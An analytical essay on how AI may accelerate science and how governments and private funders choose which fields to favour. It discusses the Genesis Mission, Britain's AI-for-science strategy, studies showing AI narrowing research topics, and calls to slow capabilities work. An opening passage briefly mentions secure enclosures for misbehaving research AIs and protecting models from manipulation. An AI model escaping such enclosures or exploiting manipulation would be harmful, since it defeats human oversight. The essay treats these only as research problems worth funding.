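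According to the guide, companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. If so, the counterfactual share should be fairly high. One of the problems is to work out why an AI system failed after a long series of steps, using only its outward behaviour. Another is to explain models automatically without producing explanations that are fluent but false. The guide also recommends secure enclosures for AI systems that do scientific research, so that a misbehaving system can't cause physical or digital harm.

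Some of the work would clearly advance capabilities as well. One problem is how to protect models from manipulation when they keep learning after release. The guide takes the position that the military benefits of such models outweigh the risks. A solution would make them safer to use and probably more widely used. One of the programme's aims is for government agencies and industry to adopt AI faster. Someone who wants the armed forces to use AI reliably will count that as a benefit, while someone who thinks they should use less of it may see it as a drawback.

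### Slowing one field while others continue

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", so that safety measures could catch up. He also called for government regulation. His proposal would slow AI capabilities research while other sciences continued. Chemists and doctors could keep using the models they had, and safety researchers would have more time before the next generation of models.

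Other leaders disagreed about whether to slow down and who should decide. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies could set a safe pace themselves, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favoured relying on independent evaluators and advisers. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters of a voluntary slowdown and Huang as an opponent.

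#### Competition

If three companies have equally advanced models and one halves its pace, the best available model still improves as fast as before. In June Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change who leads, and called for a global arrangement to slow or pause AI development that each side could verify. Governments would need a similar arrangement, since each may fear that its rivals will continue in secret.

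Companies also have financial reasons to keep going. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, in what could be the largest such sale ever. A company in that position may sincerely want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do so first.

Competition is a good reason to doubt that one company's restraint will delay powerful AI by much, but it is a weaker objection to an agreement with inspections. This is because AI research needs large, expensive data centres, which are easier to find than a small biology laboratory. However, inspectors would also have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research.

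#### Delayed cures

Slower AI research could also delay medicine. If it held up everything on Trefethen's list by six months, as many as 1.8 million more people could die. A slowdown that reduced the chance of human extinction by one in 4,400 would save about the same number of people in expectation, counting only the eight billion now alive.

The medical delay would probably be much shorter than the delay to AI. In the earlier example of a ten-year project, speeding up the four years of analysis 20 times instead of 40 times adds about five weeks. If that delay applied to the whole list, it could still lead to up to 360,000 deaths, but reducing extinction risk by one in 22,000 would offset them.

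Amodei expects better models to shorten the laboratory and clinical stages of biology too. If he is right, waiting for those models would also delay these stages, so slowing AI research would lose more time. People who think AI poses almost no risk of extinction will see little benefit to justify that loss. People who think the risk is several per cent could accept a long delay, but only if they also expect the slowdown to reduce the risk.

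#### What has happened since

Less than two months after Amodei's essay, METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. The estimate covers a full year of progress, and most of that year came before the essay, so it doesn't show that Anthropic ignored its chief executive. A measurement covering only the months after September would be a fairer test.

The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that removing so much evidence made the report harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That concern is reasonable for anyone who wants the field to slow down, though it also suits a company that wants to protect its lead.

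McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. The company also plans to let outside evaluators work inside it permanently, separately from METR's assessment. These evaluators could settle some of the remaining questions if they can publish the overall pace and the share of computing power that goes to safety, neither of which would show a competitor how to build a better model.

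## Fields that AI helps less

Some of the world's richest companies back AI research, but few back field ecologists, who count and measure living things outdoors. Most field ecologists don't yet use AI, and they can lose funding to scientists who do, even if their own work is as good as before. Suppose a funder spends £100 million a year on the best applications from all sciences, and ecologists submit five of every 100 good ones, which wins them £5 million. If AI lets everyone else write twice as many good applications, ecologists will submit five of every 195 and win about £2.6 million.

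Researchers may also move to fields that AI helps more. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (Tan, Chen and Bu, 2026) found that papers outside computer science that cited AI research generally received more citations over the next five years than those that didn't. The advantage varied substantially between fields, which gives young scientists a reason to choose a field where it is large. A field that loses enough students will later have too few scientists to train new ones.

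Funders could put these fields at a further disadvantage by treating the use of AI as a mark of merit. The International Science Council's *Critical Issues for the Uptake of AI in Science* warns that "AI intensity" may come to decide who gets money, which could close off research that doesn't use AI. The neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, writes that funders and policymakers already seem to treat AI as a "magic accelerant". Neither is firm evidence of how funders behave, because the council describes a possibility and Requarth gives an impression.

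### Forty-one million papers

The best-known evidence that AI narrows science comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. The study covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics because researchers in those fields develop AI methods themselves.

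A language model trained to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts identified about 311,000 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total. Experts labelled 1,320 papers by hand as a check, and the model scored 0.875 against their labels, where 1 would be perfect.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took about 7.3 years to become project leaders, compared with 8.7 years for the others.

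To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects are close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same discipline, measured how far the most distant paper in each batch was from the batch's centre, and repeated this 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and the gap appeared in all six disciplines. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds", in which many people work on topics close to a popular result without building on each other's work.

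### Cause or selection

Much of the gain to individual authors probably comes from who chooses to use AI. Scientists count as AI users in the study if they have published a paper that uses AI, and people who write many papers have more chances to do that. If 1% of papers used AI at random, a scientist with five papers would have a 5% chance of counting as an AI user, and one with 100 papers would have a 63% chance. AI users would then look more productive even if AI made no difference.

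Hao and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing scientists who started using AI in their third year with others who had done equally well until then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users received 24% more citations and published 10% more papers. A 10% gain is much smaller than a threefold one, and the matched scientists may still have differed in ambition or equipment. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause.

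The headline figures have also changed a lot between versions. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to two US senators, cites an earlier version in which AI users published 67% more papers and became team leaders four years sooner.

The narrowing is even harder to interpret, because the 4.63% compares AI papers with other papers and doesn't track science over time. Suppose 100 scientists each study a different topic. If ten newcomers use AI to study three of those topics, AI papers will look narrow, but no topic will have lost anyone. If ten of the original scientists switch to using AI on those three topics instead, AI papers will look equally narrow, but up to ten topics will have nobody left.

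Hao and colleagues also looked at why some topics attract more AI. Funding explained almost none of the difference, since topics where AI papers were more likely to have grants didn't use noticeably more AI. This is some evidence that funders haven't driven the pattern so far, although the latest government programmes are too new to have affected the data much.

The amount of data in a topic mattered more, and its correlation with AI use rose from 0.24 in the early decades to 0.43 since 2023. But Hao and colleagues estimated the amount of data from how often papers used words such as "dataset". Scientists who use AI probably write such words more often than others, so part of the correlation may be circular.

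It's also unclear how much a narrower range of topics matters. Across 252 subfields, the range of topics had almost no relationship with citations or with how far papers redirected later research. Hao and colleagues take this to mean that a wider range does no harm, but it doesn't appear to help either, at least by these measures.

### Which disciplines use AI

Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) covered far more of academia in *When AI Meets Science*, with 227 million works from 1960 to 2024. They used a language model to find the sentences in each abstract that described methods and classify whether any of those methods were AI. This let them separate works that use AI from works that only discuss it. The table shows AI's share of the works that reported any method in 2024.

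| Domain | Share using AI | Highest field | Fields below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 10.7% | Computer science, 23.5% | None |
| Life sciences | 4.4% | Neuroscience, 10% | Ecology and evolution; agricultural and biological sciences |
| Health sciences | 3.8% | Cardiology, 5.4% | None |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | Business and management, 5.7% | Education; arts and humanities |

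The true shares are probably higher, because authors often leave their methods out of the abstract. Castro-Torres and colleagues found AI in 7.6% of about 348,000 articles from one journal when they read the full text, but in only 2.1% when they used the abstracts alone. AI may also be useful in fields that rarely use it, since Gao and Wang's measure suggested that almost every discipline could benefit.

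Like Hao and colleagues, they found that AI papers cluster around a few topics. In most fields, the five most common topics had a share of AI works about 20 percentage points larger than their share of other works. This figure can't be compared directly with the 4.63%, because it counts papers in categories, while the 4.63% measures distance. Some of the database's categories are about AI methods, which may exaggerate the clustering.

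Both studies also found that AI papers get more citations. Hao and colleagues treat these as a benefit to scientists' careers, while Castro-Torres and colleagues doubt that AI papers deserve them all. One reason for their doubt is that journals retract AI papers more often in many fields. In dentistry, the retraction rate was 0.92 per 1,000 works for AI papers and 0.44 for papers using other methods. The gap was widest in education. In the physical sciences and engineering, AI papers had the highest rate in only four of 17 fields. Researchers in those fields often build AI tools as well as use them, so they may make fewer mistakes when using them. Retraction rates are a rough guide to quality because they also depend on how hard journals look for problems.

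### More papers without more progress

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, argue that AI could increase the number of papers without speeding up science. They note that between 1900 and 2015, before AI became common, the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold, but by most available measures progress stayed constant or slowed. For example, among the papers behind each year's Nobel prizes, the share less than 20 years old fell from about 90% in 1970 to about 50% in 2015.

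Narayanan and Kapoor think the large number of papers may be part of the cause. When too many papers appear for scientists to read, they fall back on famous ones and miss unfamiliar ideas. Universities also reward people for publishing often, which makes a safe project more attractive than a risky one that may yield a single paper after years of work. If AI makes papers easier to write, both problems get worse. Narayanan and Kapoor liken this faster writing to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the toll booth.

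AI can also add mistakes to research. Narayanan and Kapoor collected more than 600 papers, from 30 fields, that contain errors in their use of machine learning. A common error is to test a model on examples it was trained on, which makes it look more accurate than it is. They also cite a review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing Covid-19 with AI, none of which produced a tool that doctors could use.

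The last concern is that AI could drive people away from a field by solving its famous problems without helping them understand the solutions. Something similar happened when the mathematician William Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that other mathematicians started to leave the subject. He believed plenty of interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to follow, and newcomers expected few big theorems to be left for them to prove.

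One reader objected that the essay is about the language models of July 2025, while the people who predict enormous progress mean much more capable systems. The mathematics results of 2026 lend some support to this objection. But the objection doesn't answer the point about the toll booth, because a more capable system could also write far more papers.

AI may help scientists evaluate papers faster as well as produce them faster. Software can read every paper in a field, pick out the unusual ones and check the code behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could help find errors, but they think journals and funders will have to reward that work before many people do it.

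Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a lack of easy discoveries explains the slowdown, because better tools keep opening new fields with easy discoveries of their own. AI may be one of those tools, so this part of their argument also supports the other side. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and more cited, though this depended on how scientists used it. The greater novelty is compatible with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues measured, because each paper can be more novel than average while the group as a whole covers a narrower range of topics.

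The worry seems strongest in fields that mainly produce papers few people check. It is weaker where someone can test the result directly, for example by measuring whether a catalyst releases more hydrogen.

### When a fast field needs a slow one

Neglecting one field can slow another. Suppose chemists design five promising chemicals a year and toxicologists can test ten. A funder could move a fifth of the toxicologists' money to chemistry without delaying anything, because the toxicologists could still test eight. If AI then lets the chemists design 50 a year, moving the same money would cut the number tested from ten to eight, however many more the chemists design. Underfunding toxicology starts to hold back chemistry once chemists design more than toxicologists can test, which in this example happens because of AI.

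Toxicologists also supply the data used to train models that predict which chemicals are safe. Cutting funding for toxicology therefore means fewer tests and less data for choosing what to test.

The shortage may partly correct itself, but only where regulators require testing. A company that can't sell a chemical there until someone has tested it has good reason to pay for the test, although new toxicologists take years to train.

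If field ecology loses funding, the people who use its data are less likely to replace the money. For example, a model that estimates from satellite images how much carbon a forest holds might be trained on measurements that crews took of trees on the ground. If the fieldwork stops, the model will still produce maps, but a drought or a new pest could make them wrong, and people may not notice for years. Thousands of people might use the maps, but none of them gains enough to pay for the crews alone.

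More money doesn't speed up every part of research. In the Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues point out that drug trials also need volunteers. If AI helps design treatments for ever smaller groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from, and recruiting them could take longer.

Some fast fields hardly depend on slow ones. Number theorists, for example, don't need ecologists' beetle counts to do their work. A funder who wants to protect the budget for those counts from mathematicians' demands therefore has to argue that ecology is worth funding for its own sake.

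### Ways to protect slower fields

The simplest remedy is a reserved budget. Kapoor and Narayanan urged the senators to "deliberately fund research in areas where current AI methods don't apply" and to stop adding incentives to adopt AI. Governments have long given disciplines separate budgets. Britain, for example, has a research council for environmental science, though it didn't create the council to offset AI. A reserved budget spares ecologists from competing with many AI-assisted chemistry applications, but it can also protect weak projects. It doesn't help a field that a government chooses to leave out, such as climate science, which the American government omitted from its list of priorities for AI.

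Funders could also set aside computing power for basic research. Public supercomputers already give time to academic scientists, and some projects need little. Castro-Torres and colleagues sorted their 227 million works using 96 AI chips at a public centre in Barcelona for about 92 hours. The 1.4 million chip-hours that Britain offers to selected projects would cover roughly 158 studies of that size. Boudou and McKeon's finding suggests that extra computing power can also widen the choice of topics, but it won't help ecologists who mainly lack measurements.

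A cross-subsidy moves money from a fast field to a slow one. If a funder spends £50 million on designing chemicals with AI, a 2% levy would give toxicologists £1 million, and their budget would grow along with the number of chemicals waiting for tests. Weinberg's idea of setting basic science funding at a percentage of applied spending is similar, but there is little sign that governments have adopted either as a formula. A levy is fairest when the fast field clearly needs the slow one, so charging mathematicians to fund ecology would be harder to justify.

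The last option is to pay for data in neglected areas. Britain is trying something close to this with OpenBind and its planned pilots for collecting failed experiments. But OpenBind's measurements serve drug research, which already interests many companies. For ecology, the equivalent might be a network of cameras and sound recorders that runs for decades. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a project page for the study by Hao and colleagues, similarly argues for AI that helps scientists observe and experiment as well as think.

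More data alone may not be enough to broaden research. When Hao and colleagues compared topics with similar amounts of data, AI papers still covered a narrower range than other papers. Scientists could simply crowd around a new dataset instead. A funder could test this by listing data-poor topics, funding new measurements in a random half of them, and checking after five years whether scientists in those topics were asking more varied questions than scientists in the rest.

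## How governments and funders have chosen

Several governments and funders have published lists of the sciences they want AI to speed up, with some of their reasons. The British and American governments announced their programmes four days apart in November 2025 and favoured many of the same fields. Both considered what AI can do and what their own country is good at, but neither systematically asked whether someone else would do the work anyway or whether faster progress in a field could be dangerous.

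### The rules for the American list

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme for speeding up research with AI, on 24 November 2025. In the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department's 17 national laboratories work on nuclear weapons as well as civilian science. Trump told the department to build a shared platform of computing power, federal data, AI models and robotic laboratories.

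He gave the energy secretary 60 days to identify at least 20 challenges "of national importance" that the mission could help solve. The challenges had to span priority areas including advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and microchips. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then had 30 days to review the list and begin working with other agencies on a longer one. The secretary must update the list every year to reflect progress, new national needs, and the administration's priorities.

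The priority areas had to follow a White House memo from that September. As McKenzie (2025) reports in *AI and Quantum Among Top White House R&D Priorities for FY2027*, Kratsios wrote the memo with Trump's budget director, Russell Vought. They wanted research to be "unapologetically in service of the American people", according to E&E News' *White House realigns research budget with Trump's goals*. So two political appointees had set the general direction before the department chose any challenges. The department's own scientists may have strongly influenced the details, but Trump didn't require the secretary to consult outside scientists or the public.

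The order's safeguards cover cybersecurity, classified information, export controls and the vetting of users. These can keep data and models away from spies and criminals, but Trump didn't ask the secretary to consider whether speeding up a field might itself be dangerous. LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, points out that biotechnology regularly raises dual-use problems and sees the mission as a good opportunity to build up government oversight.

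Darío Gil, the official who leads the Genesis Mission, was more worried about delay. He told a House committee in December 2025 that he could see it failing only if "we don't move fast enough", according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. Committee members asked about AI agents acting without limits and about rivals copying the models. Gil promised strong protection but said success would depend on moving faster.

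### Twenty-six challenges

The department published its first list in February 2026. The table groups the challenges by subject.

| Subject | Challenges | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and nuclear security | 8 | Faster weapons production; tracing the origin of nuclear material |
| Energy, water and nuclear clean-up | 6 | Reactors; fusion; the electricity grid |
| Manufacturing, materials, minerals and buildings | 4 | New materials; domestic supplies of critical minerals |
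| Computing | 4 | Quantum algorithms; microchips; data centres |
| Physics and research tools | 3 | Particle accelerators; autonomous laboratories |
| Biotechnology | 1 | Biofuels and other products made with living cells |

Some challenges, such as the one on materials for nuclear weapons, could go in more than one group. But however they are grouped, 11 of the 26 concern nuclear technology, and none is mainly about medicine.

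Reducing risk was clearly a reason for choosing some of the nuclear security challenges. Three would help officials detect the spread of nuclear weapons, respond to an emergency or work out where a device came from. Three others would speed up the production of weapons or their materials. Whether faster production makes the world safer depends partly on how rivals respond, as it does with missile shields.

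### What counts as a justification

Each entry in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* includes a paragraph headed "Justification". In most entries, this paragraph mainly explains why the department is well placed to take on the challenge, rather than why the challenge deserves money more than others do.

To justify choosing biotechnology, for example, the department names five of its facilities, mentions its supercomputers and says that these will make it possible to design biological processes and scale them up quickly. For particle accelerators, it says that it has one of the world's largest collections, with plenty of data and skilled staff, and that AI would increase the return on the country's investment in them.

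These are good answers to Weinberg's question about whether a field's people are competent, but they don't show that the field matters more than another. Suppose a project would cost $50 million from scratch but only $10 million at a laboratory that already has the equipment. The equipment makes the project worthwhile if the result is worth $30 million, but not if it is worth $5 million.

Two entries give stronger reasons. The department argues that electricity companies have the data to improve the grid but avoid risk and have limited ability to develop new technology. This bears on counterfactual acceleration because it implies that progress would be slower without the programme. The department also wants to digitise 80 years of nuclear records before the paper decays, since some of the information could otherwise be lost for good.

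Some entries give speed targets without explaining how the department chose them. For nuclear power, the goal is to at least halve project times and cut operating costs by more than 50%. For the grid, it is to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve cost and reliability by at least 10%. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026), a press release, changes "at least" to "up to". Faster grid decisions also would not shorten the time it takes to build power lines.

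Gil has described a more useful test of whether AI suits a problem. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports his view that a suitable problem has "good data scaling laws", meaning that a model improves as it grows and learns from more data. Researchers can check this on a small model before paying for a large one. A team at Brookhaven National Laboratory told Gil that its physics model had passed, using 300 petabytes of data from a particle collider. The test disadvantages fields such as ecology, where a funder would first need to solve a shortage of data.

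### Money and progress after a year

Trump's order couldn't create new funding, so the Energy Department began with money it already had. In December 2025 it announced $320 million for the platform and for AI models. In March 2026 it offered another $293 million to research teams. FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams* lists technical feasibility, cost-effectiveness and scientific merit among the criteria for judging applications.

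Slides from the Department of Energy show that 17 of the 26 challenges were open to these teams. The agency in charge of nuclear weapons handles the security challenges separately, and the list of topics leaves out the challenge on buildings. Small teams could get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and large ones $6 million to $15 million over three years. Each small team must measure whether AI gives it an advantage, and the department decides after six to nine months whether the team can compete for a larger grant. This approach is sensible because the department can drop a weak idea before spending millions on it.

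The Department of Energy announced the first 278 Genesis Mission projects in July. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* puts the total funding at $250 million, including $60 million for one nuclear energy project.

Another $159 million followed in October for 12 large projects. One of them would make a database of RNA structures five times larger, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). Other researchers could use the data to train models long after the project ends, as with the Protein Data Bank.

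Other agencies joined in July, and the list grew to 33 challenges. GovConWire reports that the new ones include finding the causes of chronic disease, speeding up drug discovery, and a joint effort by six agencies to detect and trace biological threats. With the biological threats effort, risk became a reason for choosing sciences outside the nuclear field too. The expanded list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, also includes "Ensuring American Space Superiority".

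Federal agencies have together committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Pentagon accounts for more than $1.5 billion of that over two years. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation is spending over $400 million on 20 test sites and $100 million on datasets.

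It's unclear how much of the $5 billion is new. The National Institutes of Health describes its share, more than $1.2 billion, as current and planned funding that is "aligned" with its six challenges, according to UIDP, which connects universities with companies. If the institutes would have spent $1 billion of that on the same research anyway, only the other $200 million could speed up science.

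Congress has been less enthusiastic than the White House. Both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Companies have promised $2.5 billion in contributions such as computing power and access to models. Gil told FedScoop that the mission was "limited by funding" and would take a decade (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

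By late November 2026 the mission had a platform, hundreds of datasets ready for AI and about 300 funded projects. That is fast for a government, but these are resources for research, and most of the small teams can't have finished yet. It is too early to say whether the mission is on course to meet its main goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade.

### Britain's five fields

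The UK government chose engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technologies. The first American list included all of these except medical research, which was added in July. Britain chose its fields for existing strength, fit with the industrial strategy and the scope for AI-driven progress. The first two grounds concern the country more than the science, and only the third is about what AI can do. Within the five fields, ministers want to give priority to projects whose benefits citizens will notice soon, which puts slower basic research at a disadvantage.

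The government also has a target that by 2030 researchers should be able to take a drug to the point where it is ready for human trials in 100 days or less. It focuses on this early stage because it expects AI to help most there. If the work before trials now takes four years, and trials and approval take eight, meeting the target would cut the total from 12 years to about 8.3. The gain would be proportionally larger in a pandemic, when regulators and companies can shorten the later stages, as they did for Covid-19 vaccines.

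The target is something the public can check, unlike the choice of five broad fields. But a drug can be ready for trials and still be useless, so the government should also count how many of these drugs later work in patients.

The government expects faster drug discovery to help against new pathogens, including "Disease X", an unknown disease that could cause a pandemic. It also plans to consider biological security when it writes rules for using AI systems that carry out whole research projects. These are useful steps, but neither was a reason for choosing the fields. Engineering biology is on the list even though some of its methods could help someone make a weapon.

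The strategy gives little weight to how neglected a field is. It reports that three companies trying to automate scientific discovery have together raised almost $1 billion, and presents this as a sign that Britain needs to move quickly. A funder trying to speed up science for the whole world might conclude instead that other work needs public money more. The government's conclusion makes more sense if it wants British companies to share in the profits.

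The government planned to choose a few more missions in 2026. It promised to consult universities, companies, learned academies and other funders, and to have its science office look for future opportunities. This consultation is wider than the one Trump required for the American list, though ministers had already chosen the five fields.

### Choosing less in Europe and China

The European Union and China have relied less on short lists of fields. The European Commission's October 2025 strategy for AI in science centres on RAISE, a virtual institute meant to pool computing power, data and talent for researchers in many disciplines. In its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025, China's State Council called for wider use of AI across science and technology, including the social sciences.

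Officials still have to choose who gets the computing time, but this approach lets scientists in unfashionable fields apply. However, a large pool may go mostly to the fields that already have the data and skills to use it.

### Private money

Private funders may now have more to spend on these goals than the American government has committed to Genesis. The Institute for Progress' *IFP Update* (2026) estimates that funders such as the OpenAI Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative are putting more than $25 billion into AI for science and "AI resilience", meaning preparation for the risks of advanced AI. It doesn't break down the total, but most of it is probably the $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation said in October 2025 it would initially commit to curing diseases and to AI resilience.

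The OpenAI Foundation treats both benefit and risk as reasons to spend. It also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it could gain financially if AI becomes essential to medicine. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg founded, starts from a single goal, which is to help scientists cure, prevent or manage all diseases by the end of the century. This rules out most physics and chemistry, except work that helps medicine, but almost any basic biology could qualify.

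*The Launch Sequence*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), contains ten proposals for speeding up science and seven for security. IFP gives clearer reasons for its choices than any other list here. It wants projects whose benefits companies won't deliver quickly enough, or that deal with risks companies have too little reason to solve. IFP mostly finds money for projects instead of funding them itself. For each new proposal it publishes, it pays the writers $10,000 and helps them find funders and someone to run the project.

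The proposals are much narrower than the governments' challenges. One would build a database of a million peptides, which are short chains of the units that make up proteins, to train a model that looks for antibiotics. Another would release what the US drug regulator knows about failed biotechnology products, so that AI can learn from them. A third would collect the genetic data needed to recognise outbreaks of new pathogens.

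Neglected work can later attract funding, however. One proposal on IFP's list, from August 2025, is for autonomous laboratories that test new materials. Investors and governments have since put large sums into that kind of work, so the case for giving it extra money is weaker today. The list would be more useful to funders if it recorded which proposals had since found other backers.

### The lists side by side

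The table compares the reasons behind the three most detailed lists.

| Reason for choosing | Genesis Mission | UK strategy | The Launch Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Yes. The mission must be able to help with each challenge | Yes. Scope for AI-driven progress is one of three grounds | Yes. Many proposals deal with missing data or slow testing |
| Benefit | Yes, for Americans, though few entries estimate it | Yes, especially benefits that people will notice soon | Yes, for the world's most important problems |
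| Neglectedness | Rarely. The grid is an exception | Not a stated ground | Yes. It is the main ground |
| Risk | For some nuclear and biological challenges | As a condition on using AI, but not for choosing fields | Yes. Seven of 17 proposals are about security |
| National advantage | Yes. It is central | Yes. It lies behind two of three grounds | Sometimes. Several proposals aim to protect American AI |

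The two governments differ most from IFP over national advantage. If a British team makes a discovery six months before an American team would have, the world gets it six months sooner, and Britain may also gain a company and thousands of jobs. A minister who answers to British voters can reasonably care about both.

Several governments then back the same fields, so each extra programme can add less. Suppose two countries each run a fusion programme with an independent 30% chance of reaching a certain goal. Either programme alone would raise the world's chance of success from zero to 30%, but adding the second raises it only to 51%. Each government can still claim a 30% chance for its own programme, so their combined contribution will look larger than it is. Governments could avoid some of this overlap by agreeing to share data or by backing different approaches to the same problem.

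AI Forge began with safety problems that companies had little reason to solve, which shows that the American government can choose problems because others neglect them. Officials could add the same test to the Genesis list by asking who else is working on each challenge and when they would probably succeed.

### The missing climate research

In *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), the computer scientist Emmanuel Jeannot criticises the American list for omitting climate science. He writes that the omission is "not by accident", because the Trump administration has downgraded climate research and steered the Department of Energy away from it. He finds this especially troubling because the mission's computers will use a great deal of energy.

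The list mostly supports Jeannot, since none of its 26 entries mentions climate change. He was writing in June, before the expansion, but GovConWire's summary of the July challenges doesn't mention climate either. It covers health, energy, infrastructure, manufacturing and national security.

Some of the underlying science is included under another name. The challenge called "Predicting U.S. Water for Energy" covers the water cycle, including clouds, rivers and groundwater, and would draw on the model the department built of the whole Earth system. One of the funded projects uses AI weather models to study how clouds, turbulence and land affect the water cycle, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Better cloud models would also help climate scientists, because clouds are a major source of uncertainty in predictions of warming.

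But the department wants forecasts for weeks to years ahead, while someone planning a sea wall needs forecasts for the next 50 years. The entry also describes water mainly as useful for producing energy. The energy challenges could raise or lower emissions. Fusion, nuclear and geothermal power could replace fossil fuels, but one aim of the underground energy challenge is to extract more oil and gas.

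Britain also left climate science off its list, even though ministers mention better flood forecasts as a benefit of AI. Such a gap could therefore have explanations other than Trump's hostility to climate research. Any government that chooses fields for their industrial value is likely to leave out research whose benefits are spread across the world.

#### Who sets the questions

Jeannot's larger worry is that a few political and industrial actors will take control of the scientific agenda. He argues that once scientists depend on one large AI system, work outside its priorities will become slower, less visible and harder to fund, even if nobody bans it. He points out that nobody planned the discovery of penicillin or of the bacterium that causes most stomach ulcers.

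There is some evidence for this. Kratsios helped write the memo that set the priority areas and then reviewed the list, and the energy secretary must keep the list in line with the president's priorities. UIDP observes that a national programme that gives researchers access to AI computing increasingly appears to serve only Genesis. If so, the mission affects scientists who never applied to it. Politics has also influenced which companies take part. Anthropic was among the first partners, but FedScoop found in March 2026 that the mission's website no longer listed the company after a dispute with the Pentagon.

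On the other hand, Genesis is still small compared with American science. The agencies and companies together have announced about $7.5 billion, though Jeannot describes its cost as tens of billions, while the federal government spends roughly $200 billion a year on research and development. Scientists also proposed the projects, and universities lead most of them. One of the challenges, on unifying physics, is about dark matter and other questions with no obvious commercial use.

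The government can also defend its choices by pointing out that the Department of Energy can move fastest where it already has data, machines and experts. Speed matters to officials because they believe they are in a race for technological leadership. Gil says the purpose is to help scientists "ask even better questions". Researchers in other fields could later benefit from the same tools if the platform works and the government gives them access. The government could show that it is doing so by publishing how much computing time goes to projects outside the listed challenges.

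A later government could add climate science to the list at the next yearly review and run climate models on the same supercomputers, but it couldn't go back and take measurements of rain, ice and oceans that nobody had paid for.

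## Who should decide, and under what checks

American officials and British ministers chose which sciences to favour, and scientists then competed for the money. Michael Polanyi made the best-known argument against working in that order in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He imagines a group trying to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each helper takes a share of the pieces away to work on alone, few of the pieces will fit together. The helpers do better working in sight of one another, because each piece placed shows the others what they can do next. A supervisor who directed every move would slow the group to the speed of one person.

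Scientists follow each other's work by reading published results. Each chooses a problem that is hard enough to use their abilities but not too hard to solve. Polanyi thinks science advances fastest when the most competent person decides each step, and that central direction would almost stop it.

Polanyi wants research money to follow scientific opinion, meaning scientists' shared judgement of which people and subjects are most promising. Nobody understands all of science, but each scientist can judge neighbouring fields, and these overlaps link even distant fields such as astronomy and medicine. He doesn't mind whether the money comes from a ministry or a private donor, as long as it follows that opinion.

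Polanyi's main evidence is a failed attempt at planning. In 1945 the committee that advised on British university funding asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects. Polanyi objected, but he helped write the chemistry list, which he found vague and trivial. A year later the society sent the universities seven recommendations, including one for a strong school of analytical chemistry. Polanyi was a professor of chemistry at Manchester, but nobody there mentioned it to him. He concluded that a central authority can't improve on what scientists do by themselves. One committee with no money to hand out is weak evidence for that, because scientists can ignore its list much more easily than one with $293 million attached.

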